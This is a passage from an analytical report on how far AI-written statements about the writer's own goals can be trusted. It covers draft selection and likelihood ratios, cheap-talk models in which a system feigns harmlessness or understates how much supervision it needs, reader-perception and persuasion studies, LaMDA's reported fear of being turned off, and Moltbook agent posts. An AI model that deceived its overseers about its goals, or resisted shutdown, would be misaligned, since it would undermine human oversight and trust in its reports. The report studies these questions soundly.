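| None of 8, with all published | 43% | 85% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Exactly one of 50, with all published | 3% | 37% | 0.08 | under 1% |

The reader sees the same sentence whether one draft contains it or all of them do. An editor looking for any alarming sentence, rather than one chosen beforehand, has even more chances to find one, as if there were more drafts.

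Publishing every draft lets readers count how many contain the sentence. Each draft with the sentence multiplies the odds by 5, and each draft without it multiplies them by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. One in eight therefore gives 5 × 0.92⁷, or about 2.8, and two in eight would give about 15. Full publication can give a lower ratio than the editor's report of "at least one", 2.8 against 3.8, because that report leaves open the possibility of two or more, which would raise the odds much further.

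The editor's report that at least one of fifty drafts contained the sentence should make the reader slightly more suspicious of a harmful goal. But if the editor publishes all fifty and only one contains it, the reader should become much less suspicious, because a system with that goal would have produced about five such drafts.

Readers often don't know how many drafts there were. If 8 and 200 seem equally likely, we have to average the probabilities before dividing, which gives a ratio of about 1.4. This is much closer to the ratio for 200 drafts than for 8, because the editor's finding the sentence makes it more likely that there were many drafts.

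An editor who keeps the drafts can withhold evidence but can't forge it. Economists call this verifiable disclosure, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with communication in which the speaker can say anything. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, explains why disclosure can lead everyone to reveal their evidence. Whoever has the most favourable evidence shows it. Silence then suggests something worse, so whoever has the next most favourable evidence shows that too, and so on. By this reasoning, if a publisher could easily release the drafts but doesn't, that counts somewhat against its story. But the argument requires both sides to agree on what counts as favourable, and a newspaper may withhold eight bad essays just because it thinks nobody wants to read them.

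All these calculations assume that the drafts are independent, meaning that once we know whether the system has the goal, finding the sentence in one draft doesn't make it more likely in the next. Separate random draws from one network with one prompt are independent in this sense. But the reader doesn't know how often this network produces the sentence with this prompt, and the 10% and 2% are averages over many networks and prompts. Perhaps something in the prompt's wording leads nearly any system to write the sentence.

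In the extreme case where all the drafts are copies of one another, eight alarming drafts would give a ratio of 5, while a calculation that treats them as independent gives 5⁸, or 390,625. But selection would not weaken the evidence, because an editor would be choosing among identical drafts, and the ratio for "at least one" would stay at 5. Present-day assistants produce drafts that closely resemble one another, so they are nearer to this extreme than GPT-3 was.

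### Training that favours one answer

Post-training rewards the same answers whatever goals a system has. Before this training, for example, systems without a harmful goal might answer "I would never want to hurt anyone" 90% of the time, and systems with one 45% of the time. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.5, so the answer is mildly reassuring. If the developers then reward the answer until the rates are 99% and 98%, the ratio rises to about 0.99, and the answer becomes more common but gives almost no evidence about a system's goals.

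Anthropic trains its Claude models towards a published document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values it intends Claude to have. Anthropic says that Claude uses the document to construct training data, including answers that fit those values and rankings of possible answers. In the constitution, Anthropic acknowledges that it inevitably shapes how Claude sees itself and that a commercial incentive might affect which traits it brings out. It also allows that its models may have acquired flawed values without being aware of it. A model with flawed values could well have learned the same sentences about caring for people as a model with the intended ones.

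Experiments also suggest that post-training favours some self-descriptions. Šekrst found that one stage made first-person AI language the default and a later stage suppressed other affirmations. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models describe themselves more favourably than they describe AI assistants in general.

Training can still be good evidence about a system's goals. If a method usually produces systems that mean well, a reader who knows the developer used it should lower the odds of a harmful goal before reading any of the system's text. The reader shouldn't lower the odds again when the system says it means well, because they have already counted the training that produced that statement.

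### A system that gains by appearing harmless

Nothing so far depends on the system wanting anything from its readers. If it does want them to trust it, it has its own reason to give the reassuring answer. Economists study this situation as cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines as messages that are free to send, don't bind the speaker and can't be verified.

In the first example, Sally is applying to a company called Rayco, which has one job for an able person and another for a less able one. Only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can ask her. In the second example, the demanding job pays better and her performance is hard to monitor. She wants that job whatever her ability, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim to be able.

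A system that would get more freedom by seeming safe resembles Sally in the second example, because it wants people to think it harmless whether or not it is. Sobel calls the result pooling. Every type of speaker sends the same message, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener learns nothing. He writes that cheap talk can inform a listener only if different types of speaker want different responses.

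Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when the speaker's and the listener's interests partly agree. The speaker reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and more information can get through the closer their preferences are. (Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in one of the proofs, but the theorem stands.)

Suppose a system knows how much supervision it needs on a scale from 0 to 1. Its developers consider every value equally likely and want to supply exactly the right amount. The system wants 0.1 less than that, and each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the amount supplied and the amount it wants. If the developers believed the exact figures the system reported, it would understate its need by 0.1. The developers would learn to add 0.1 back, and the system would then understate by more.

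Two vague messages can still carry information, however. Systems that need more than 0.7 say "a lot" and the rest say "not much", and the developers respond with the middle of each range, 0.85 or 0.35. A system that needs 0.8 wants 0.7, but it tells the truth because "not much" would get it only 0.35, which is further from 0.7 than 0.85 is. A system that needs exactly 0.7 wants 0.6 and is indifferent between the messages, since both responses are 0.25 away. As the gap between what the system and the developers want widens, the boundary between the two messages moves up. When the gap reaches 0.25, the boundary reaches 1, so every system says "not much" and the message carries no information.

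Cheap talk can therefore stay informative when the system would be worse off if people were badly wrong about it. Some overlap of interests is more common than one might think, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes. But in Sobel and Crawford's model the listener knows how far the speaker's preferences differ from his own, and with a language model that difference is a large part of what we are trying to find out.

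Farrell and Rabin also discuss statements about what the speaker plans to do. Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and she tells him which restaurant she is going to. He can believe her for two reasons. Her statement is self-signaling, meaning that she wants him to believe it only if it is true. It is also self-committing, meaning that if he believes it, she has a reason to go there. "I will not harm you" is not self-signaling if a system with harmful plans would also want us to believe it. It may not be self-committing either, because people who believe it may relax their supervision and make harm easier.

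These models assume a speaker that chooses its words to get what it wants, and a language model may not do that. Farrell and Rabin note that even people seem to lie less than game theory suggests, and training for honesty might also make a system lie less. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20% of systems with a harmful goal would admit it when asked, and 1% of systems without one would falsely admit it. A denial then has a ratio of about 0.8 and an admission a ratio of 20. On these assumptions, we should take admissions much more seriously than denials, provided that nobody supplied the words of the admission, as the researchers did in the paperclip case.

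### What raises the ratio

The most direct way to get better evidence is to use a neutral prompt, which doesn't ask for either answer or supply the speaker's opinions. Such prompts are hard to write. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites work by Ben-Zion and colleagues in which anxiety-inducing prompts raised models' scores on anxiety questionnaires and relaxing prompts partly lowered them. A passage that never mentions goals might bias statements about goals in the same way. Using many differently worded prompts guards against this and also makes the drafts more nearly independent.

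Readers also need the prompt, the number of drafts, and either every draft or at least one picked at random. It helps if the researchers decide which statements will count as alarming before they read any drafts. Otherwise they can search 200 harmless drafts for whatever looks worst.

Statements deserve the most attention when neither the prompt nor the training favoured them. Such statements can be hard to recognize. Claude's mild disagreement with its constitution, for example, may be partly a result of training, because Anthropic asks in that document to hear about disagreement. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a model learned to make certain decisions and later began to describe them faithfully. Nobody had explicitly trained it to report on itself, so rewards for saying the right thing can't explain the match. A statement about a goal would be similarly strong evidence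 if nobody had asked for it or rewarded it and it correctly predicted something surprising that the system later did.

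## Experiments on readers: how fluency and apparent sincerity are judged

Most readers judge whether a writer is sincere by impression rather than by calculating likelihood ratios, and psychologists have measured how accurate such impressions are. We can use their experiments to decide how much weight to give the feeling that a model is sincere, but not to determine a model's goals, because the experiments only measure readers.

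### Detecting lies told by people

People are poor judges of sincerity even when the speaker is human. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without special training or lie detectors. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognized 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. According to *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011), accuracy varies little between settings, and individuals barely differ in their ability.

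The judges believed 61% of the truths and 53% of the lies, so they were about 1.15 times as likely to believe a truth as a lie (the likelihood ratio). If half of all statements are lies, about 54% of the statements that judges believe will be true. Judges can therefore tell truths from lies slightly better than chance, but their belief is little help in deciding whether a single statement is true.

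Bond and DePaulo put part of the blame on the stereotype that liars are tormented by guilt, fidget and avoid eye contact. Most liars excuse their own lies and feel little guilt, so they don't fit the stereotype, though an honest person with a lot at stake sometimes does. Readers can't see fidgeting or averted eyes in text, so those who rely on the stereotype will find nothing suspicious in a language model's fluent prose.

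### Cues to machine authorship

Readers also use style to decide whether a person wrote a text. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) report six experiments in which 4,600 participants read 7,600 self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings. People had written some of these, and language models of the time had generated the rest. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50 to 52% of the time. Neither paying them for accuracy nor telling them after each answer whether they were right made much difference.

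The participants agreed with one another more often than chance would explain, so they must have relied on some of the same misleading cues. They often gave family, life experience and a warm, genuine tone as reasons for thinking an author was human. Jakesch and colleagues then compared the features that swayed readers with those that distinguished human-written texts from generated ones.

| Feature of the text | Effect on readers' judgements | Actual association |
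|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | Odds of judging it machine-written up 10.5% | Odds of machine authorship up 23% |
| Repetition | Up 8% | Up 47% |
| Grammatical errors | Up 5% | Down 15% |
| Long words or rare word pairs | More often judged machine-written | More common in human writing |
| First-person wording or family topics | More often judged human | No significant association |

A rule based only on nonsense and repetition would have been right 58.8% of the time. Participants did worse because they also used other cues.

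Jakesch and colleagues then exploited these mistakes. They trained software to predict which texts readers would take for human writing, and used its predictions to select model-generated self-descriptions. New readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with only 51.7% of the self-descriptions people had written. Selection had made the texts seem more human without any improvement in the models that wrote them.

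Readers have since learned some of the habits of model prose. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters looked for survey answers that participants had got from a language model. The study's detection rules also flagged 80% of the participants the raters suspected. The paper suggests that the raters did well mainly because people who use models this way aren't yet trying to hide it. A reader who correctly identifies a machine's writing still doesn't know whether any goal lies behind it.

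### Warm and emotional wording

People have attributed minds to chatbots since ELIZA, a very simple program thought to have been the first chatbot. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, saw how readily users credited it with understanding. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) recounts that he called this "powerful delusional thinking".

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues had 115 people, aged about 21 on average, talk to a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. Everyone knew that it was an AI. For about half of the participants, the researchers changed the chatbot's instructions between conversations so that it wrote with minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised ratings of the chatbot's human-likeness by 1.3 points on a seven-point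 scale and trust in it by 0.6. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points but had no clear effect on human-likeness.

The other participants interacted with a chatbot whose empathy varied with its instructions. They found it more human-like both when it showed that it understood their feelings and when it claimed to share them, but only showing understanding made them trust it more.

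The same network wrote all these replies, so the differences in warmth and empathy came from the prompts. Readers who trusted the warmer version more were responding to the researchers' choice of prompt, although they might well have said they were judging what the chatbot was like.

A model's statements about itself matter most here. Kang and Yun (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, showed 123 participants passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model. Participants were more inclined to see consciousness in passages where the model reflected on its own thinking or expressed its own emotions, and less inclined to in passages that focused on knowledge. Kang and Yun didn't ask about goals, but a model that writes about what it wants is usually also reflecting on itself and expressing feelings, so such writing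 probably makes readers more willing to attribute intentions to it too.

Ordinary assistants write in human-like ways much of the time. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tested four systems for 14 human-like behaviours, using 960 simulated conversations with each. First-person pronouns and validation of the user appeared in more than half of every system's messages. Many of the other behaviours first appeared only after several exchanges, so a test with a single question would have missed them. The researchers then had 1,101 people talk to either a highly or a minimally human-like version of a chatbot, and the measured behaviours predicted how human-like the chatbot seemed to them.

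A model can also seem caring while following a formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), readers compared replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Replies by people with a background in psychology had an average empathy score of 3.71, while replies by three language models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20.

However, people who see a mind in a system don't necessarily rely on it more. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 Americans which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then let them change their answers after seeing advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. The advice actually came from earlier participants, so that the researchers could control its accuracy. Although 57% allowed some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious, the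 median consciousness rating was only 6 on a scale from 1 to 100. Participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious were no more likely to take the advice, but those who thought it more intelligent were.

In this study, "intelligence" included planning, choosing and deciding, which are closer than consciousness to intention as this report uses the word. On average, participants rated ChatGPT 59 out of 100 for these abilities and 12 for feelings such as fear and hope. Many people who doubt that a model feels anything are therefore still willing to believe that it plans and decides.

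### Persuasion without conviction

People often argue better for what they believe, but there is good reason not to infer from a convincing text that its author believes it. In three of the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and human persuaders argued for assigned positions on British policy, and participants weren't told which kind of partner they had. In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about something unrelated. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points.

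The systems' advantage over the human persuaders seems to have come mainly from the quantity of information they gave. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, this fell to about 12, and they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The systems didn't gain their advantage by sounding more passionate, since they used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and controlling for such markers of conviction didn't reduce the advantage.

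Participants were also bad at noticing when their partner's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the partner had "lied or made things up". Bond and DePaulo found the same weakness in lie detection, although a false claim about policy need not be a lie.

In a fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence, and people rated the model as more empathetic. The researchers chose both the charity and the method of persuasion, and could presumably have assigned the model another charity, so its success is not evidence that it had a goal of its own that favoured giving.

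### What a sincere style costs

A sincere style can be evidence that a person is sincere because it may be harder or riskier to fake than to produce honestly. Someone who doesn't care will seldom spend an evening writing a long, attentive letter to a grieving friend. A false friend must also keep up the act for years and may lose the friendship if it fails. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judge already knew the speaker, so their judges' low accuracy doesn't show that we can learn nothing about the sincerity of people we know well.

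A language model can write the same letter in seconds whether or not it has any goal involving the friend. After post-training, considerate wording is close to the default, so it is as uninformative as fluency. *Artificial Influence* (2023) adds that AI systems lack the concern for reputation that restrains people, and that they can generate many replies and use the most persuasive one, like a politician with a team of speechwriters. Developers do have reputations to protect, which gives them a reason both to prevent lies and to make a system sound kind.

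Training could make some features of style informative again. For example, if developers rewarded a model for sounding confident only when it was right, readers could treat its confidence as evidence that it was right. In practice, the incentives often favor sounding confident even when the model is wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research that traces overconfident wording partly to training on people's preferences, because people prefer answers that sound certain. Statements about goals would be harder to make informative through training, because developers can't easily check them.

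### Readers who know the author is a machine

Several experiments have tested whether readers allow for all this when they know that a machine wrote the text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies. Some read that an expert AI had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Nearly everyone given the AI label believed it, but support rose only about one point less with that label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be chance. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was.

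*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports a similar result for conversations about personal decisions. Of 520 participants, roughly half knew they were talking to an AI, and the others talked to a model playing a human. The two groups did not differ significantly in how far their decisions shifted.

Other studies do find a penalty for AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. In another study in the survey, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source less competent, but rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it.

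Familiarity with language models doesn't seem to stop readers from attributing minds to them either. In Kang and Yun's study, participants thought AI consciousness more likely if they knew more about language models and used chatbots more often. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review that found users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge don't have them. Some of this may just be a manner of speaking, as when people say a car doesn't want to start.

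These results don't fully answer the objection. An argument for a policy can be good whoever makes it, so readers of Gallegos and colleagues' messages may have been right to ignore the label. But the credibility of "I want to help you" depends on the speaker, and people might discount it heavily if they knew a machine had written it. None of the labelling experiments tested a model's statements about its own goals. The closest evidence is from Kadambi and colleagues, whose participants knew they were talking to an AI and still trusted it more when it was instructed to be warm.

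Telling people what a chatbot has been instructed to do has a much larger effect than labeling it as AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy and was instructed to hide that it was trying to persuade them. It moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The label can have added little information, since 98 to 99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. A third group saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points, and they rated the conversation as more manipulative.

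The experiment can't show which part of this disclosure mattered, and it concerned a purpose that people had given the chatbot, not one it had formed itself. But it suggests that readers can correct for a prompt if they see it in time. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants saw the instructions before the conversation began, whereas the Guardian put GPT-3's instructions at the end of the article.

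## Published AI texts whose production has been examined

Readers seldom learn how an AI-written text was produced. The Guardian did disclose that it had edited GPT-3's op-ed. Some record also exists for an interview with a Google chatbot, posts on a social network for AI agents, and the newsletter of a retired Anthropic model. Each of these texts reads as a model's statement to people about what it is or what it wants.

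### The LaMDA interview

LaMDA was a language model that Google built for conversation. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, testing LaMDA-based chatbots for hate speech persuaded Blake Lemoine, a Google researcher, that the model had a sense of personhood. In March 2022 he and an unnamed collaborator interviewed it, and they presented the result to colleagues in an internal document. Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient* reported that The Washington Post obtained the document and that Google put Lemoine on leave after he spoke out.

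In the interview, LaMDA calls itself a person, claims to have a soul and describes being lonely. It also makes statements that sound like goals. When Lemoine asks what it fears, it replies that it has "a very deep fear of being turned off", which would be "exactly like death", and it later objects to becoming "an expendable tool". Lemoine (2022), in *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, finds that LaMDA returns throughout the conversation, sometimes without prompting, to its desire to be known, heard and respected as a person.

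LaMDA said it wanted people to know it was sentient, but its interviewers had supplied that desire near the start of the conversation. Lemoine wrote that he was "generally assuming" LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if this was true. "Absolutely," it replied. He later told it that the purpose of the conversation was to convince more engineers that it was a person. His collaborator compared it to Johnny 5, a film robot who becomes conscious and struggles to make people believe it, and LaMDA soon wrote that it needed more friends like Johnny 5's.

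A note at the end of the document explains the editing. The "interview" combines four conversations Lemoine had on 28 March with five his collaborator had on 30 March. Lemoine and his collaborator cut it to a length people would enjoy reading, changed the order of some exchanges, and left out tangents that did not bear directly on sentience. They also rewrote some of their own questions, including the one about what LaMDA would like people to know, and marked these as edited. Lemoine describes LaMDA's responses as verbatim, but adds that they sometimes joined its replies to prompts such as "continue" into a single answer.

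In the shorter opening note to the public version, Lemoine says that they edited "our prompts but never LaMDA's responses", but he doesn't mention the reordering or the joined answers. As far as we know, nobody changed LaMDA's words, but a verbatim answer can still mislead when the published question differs from the one the model received.

This editing may have caused one contradiction. LaMDA writes that it sometimes goes days without talking to anyone and starts to feel lonely. In its next answer, it writes that people feel lonely after days of separation and that it doesn't have that separation. The question between the two answers is marked as edited, and according to the note, such edits usually come where the interviewers combined text from different conversations. So the transcript may present statements from two conversations as one train of thought.

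Lemoine found that LaMDA generated different personas, some of whose properties could vary from one conversation to another while others seemed fairly stable. The merging also hides this finding, which he considered one of the most important things he had learned. An intention, in the sense used here, has to persist across situations, so we would want to know the stable properties, but the document doesn't list them. Google's software also returned only the highest-rated of the replies that LaMDA produced, so the interviewers didn't see the others.

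LaMDA's stated fear of being turned off is harder to dismiss than its stated desire for recognition, because nobody had mentioned switching it off, at least in the published version of the conversation. But Lemoine's question presupposed that LaMDA was afraid of something, and by then the conversation was about a sentient AI, a character whose fears are familiar from fiction. LaMDA also generated text saying that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family and meditated every day, and Lemoine remarked that it often described things it hadn't done, such as being in a classroom. If it made up experiences to suit the conversation, it could have made up a fear in the same way.

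ZDNet's *Sentient?* reached the opposite verdict to Lemoine's, judging from the roughly 5,000-word edited transcript that LaMDA seemed like a typical chatbot. Neither reading compares the interview with a conversation in which the interviewers assumed that LaMDA was not sentient and invited it to help them convince their colleagues of that. The published interview includes some sceptical questions but no such conversation. If LaMDA had agreed just as readily in that case, its "Absolutely" in the published interview would be no evidence of what it wanted.

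### Moltbook and the timing of posts

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a discussion site that looks like Reddit. Only AI agents, programs that use a language model to act on their owners' behalf, are supposed to post on it. Within days, agents were discussing their own consciousness, declaring humanity obsolete and promoting "Crustafarianism", a religion about crustaceans. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

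*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts how easily people could take part in Moltbook. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and the news site 404 Media found that anyone could post as any agent through an unsecured database. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several famous screenshots either were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site.

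Li tried to use the timing of the agents' posts to work out which of the real posts were autonomous. Most agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, a cycle called the heartbeat. At first Moltbook's instructions set the interval at four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post fairly regularly, but a person can tell it to post at any time.

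Li measured how regularly an account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the mean gap, a ratio called the coefficient of variation. Gaps of 4, 4, 4.5 and 3.5 hours give about 0.1, while gaps of half an hour, 1, 12 and 2.5 hours have the same mean but give a value above 1. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as leaning autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

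The data covered 226,938 posts over fourteen days. Li could classify only accounts with at least five posts, which were 9,838 of the 55,932. Of these, 15.3% leaned autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The accounts classified as human-influenced were therefore just under 10% of all accounts, and those classified as leaning autonomous were under 3%.

Li then looked for the first post on each of six viral topics and compared how common each topic was before and after a shutdown of the site.

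| Topic | Timing of the first account to post on it | Fall in the topic's share after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
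| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the six began with a clearly autonomous account. Li takes this as strong evidence that people staged the headline-making posts, but the evidence is weaker than that. Only four of the first accounts had a timing class, and only 15.3% of all classifiable accounts leaned autonomous. If we picked four classifiable accounts at random, the chance that none would lean autonomous is 0.847⁴, or about 51%.

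The first post on a topic may also have little to do with what went viral. Li searched for keywords such as "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match for consciousness was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. After the shutdown, "my human" fell more than most of the other topics, but Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's own instructions, so a fall is not specific evidence of human involvement.

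### Whether irregular timing means a human

An agent can post irregularly even without human intervention, because it may write nothing when its heartbeat prompts it to check the site. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces one version of the instructions, which labels the posting step "Post (if inspired)". If an agent posts at a random fraction *p* of its checks, the coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*). For an agent that posts at one check in five, this is 0.89, well above the 0.5 cutoff for the autonomous class. To fall below the cutoff, the agent would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks. Li's method therefore tends to miss the agents that are most selective about when to post.

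In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) examined a larger set of 1.3 million posts. Of the 100 most active agents that were still running near the end of their study, 99 had irregular timing, yet they were plainly automated. One performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. They counted comments as well as posts, whereas Li deliberately excluded comments, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they do show that irregular activity needn't involve a person at the keyboard. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that Moltbook changed the heartbeat to every 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's fourteen days, which would make even an agent that followed the heartbeat exactly look less regular.

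Li checks the method mainly against Moltbook's shutdown. The site went offline on 31 January after the security breach and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that people who prompted their agents directly came back first. Elsewhere, though, Li attributes a rise in the autonomous share after the restart to scheduled agents resuming before human operators did.

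The shutdown may also have produced the irregularity it was supposed to test. Li calls it a 44-hour closure, but the dates and times in the study put it at about 68 hours. An agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one 68-hour gap from the shutdown would have a coefficient of nearly 2, which is very human by Li's standard. Li mentions removing gaps of less than a second, but not this one. If it stayed in the data, agents that posted before and after the shutdown would tend to look human because of that gap alone. This could also affect the first accounts to post on the viral topics, since they all did so before the site closed.

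Li scored the content of the posts for promotional language, signs of a completed task and forced talk of being an AI, and found no significant association with timing (0.04 on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum). Li explains this by saying that timing and content reflect different kinds of human influence. That may be right, since an owner can schedule advertisements at regular intervals. But the timing classes still have no independent support, and Li acknowledges having no set of posts known to be human-prompted or autonomous on which to test them.

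Li's study gives good reason not to assume that the viral posts were spontaneous. It doesn't establish that people wrote or ordered them, so the summary's claim that the viral narratives were "overwhelmingly human-driven" goes further than the evidence.

### Instructions, personality files and models on Moltbook

Even knowing who triggered the posts wouldn't show whose goals they expressed. Each OpenClaw agent has a personality file, SOUL.md, that goes into its prompt at the start of a session. The default version begins, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone", and includes an instruction to have opinions. Owners can rewrite the file. An agent that runs for a week without human contact and then posts about becoming someone may only be elaborating on the file's opening lines.

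Readers can't check this, because the files are stored on the owners' machines and can't be accessed from Moltbook, as *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains. *When Agents Talk* (2026) calls this arrangement, in which software carries out instructions that people wrote, "delegated agency". It adds that agents also respond to one another, so they may produce results that no owner planned. Personality files don't fully determine how agents behave either. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites a finding that agents drift from their assigned roles towards behaviour typical of their training data.

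An agent's account of its own motives can come from its instructions. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), an agent asked about its posts says it writes when it has something it wants to say, "not on a schedule, not to fill silence". Moltbook's heartbeat instructions told agents to post if they had something to say, and a later version told them not to post "just because it's been a while". If the agent had read these instructions, it could have given the same answer without having any preference about posting. If it ran on OpenClaw, a schedule also prompted it to decide whether to post.

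Moltbook changed its instructions to agents several times, and Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to compare what agents did before and after six of the changes. When the site limited what new agents could do, the average number of actions they took on their first day fell from 33 to 4. After it banned posts promoting cryptocurrency from its main forum, such posts there fell by 83%. Daily posts across the site fell by 48% around the time it began telling agents not to post merely because time had passed.

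In every forum, however, agents described themselves in similar terms, flattered one another and used much the same vocabulary. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these shared features to the underlying models, and the features that changed with the instructions to the instructions themselves.

The first half of this division is plausible, although some of the evidence is ambiguous. If Moltbook's servers enforced the limits on new agents, fewer actions wouldn't show that the agents were obeying those limits. Several changes also happened together. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that agents ignored general advice to upvote until it became an explicit step on their checklist. But after that change, the share of comments with any upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly.

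The other half is less secure, because all six changes were to Moltbook's own files and none altered the agents' personality files. A default SOUL.md shared by thousands of agents could make them sound alike, just as a shared model could. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test one model with different personality files and different models with the same file.

In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) looked at posts from April and May 2026 for strong claims on behalf of AI agents as a group, such as that agents share a common situation and have rights. Only 26 of 227 accounts made any, and two accounts made 44% of them. If the models themselves had a strong tendency to make such claims, we might expect many accounts to do so, so this suggests that something specific to a few accounts is responsible. Cha and Kim liken these accounts to the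 organizers who interpret events for a human social movement, but say that the data would look the same if prompts or training had predisposed a few busy accounts to write this way. The count is also uncertain, because they used one language model to identify strong claims, and a second model gave the same label to only 19 of the 50 it rechecked.

The Moltbook posts are therefore poor evidence of the agents' goals, even where no human intervened. An agent's hostility to humans would be better evidence if the agent had a neutral personality file and we knew it hadn't just read many posts on the same theme.

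### The Claude Opus 3 newsletter

Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it on 5 January 2026. As part of the retirement, staff held retirement interviews with the model. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes these as structured conversations for understanding a model's perspective on its retirement. Staff told Opus 3 about its deployment and how users had responded to it. Opus 3 wrote that it was "at peace" with its retirement but hoped that its "spark" would endure in some form to guide future models.

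When the interviewers asked Opus 3 about its preferences, it expressed an interest in exploring topics it was passionate about and sharing "musings, insights, or creative works" without having to answer a user's query. Anthropic then suggested a blog, and Opus 3 agreed enthusiastically.

Opus 3 accepted an offer of a blog, though some press coverage said it had requested one, and Anthropic itself writes of acting on its "request for an ongoing channel". Accepting an offer is weaker evidence of intention than making a request, since an assistant trained to be agreeable would probably have accepted an offer of a podcast too. Opus 3's interest in sharing reflections is somewhat better evidence, because the question apparently didn't mention writing. However, Anthropic's announcement quotes only short passages from the interviews, so we can't tell what had already come up. The interviewers had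 at least told Opus 3 how users responded to it, and many of those users loved its philosophical monologues.

Anthropic calls the interviews an imperfect way to learn a model's preferences, because the context, the model's confidence that the interview is legitimate, and its trust in the company can all bias the answers. It also says it is uncertain about the moral status of its models. Even so, The Decoder complained in the headline of its report that Anthropic couldn't stop humanizing its models.

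Claude Opus 3's newsletter, Claude's Corner, began on 25 February 2026 with an essay titled "Greetings from the other side of the AI frontier", according to MindStudio's *Claude Opus 3 Wasn't Retired*. Anthropic planned weekly essays for at least three months. Its staff would review each essay and post it by hand without editing it, with "a high bar for vetoing any content". Anthropic also said that Opus 3 doesn't speak for the company.

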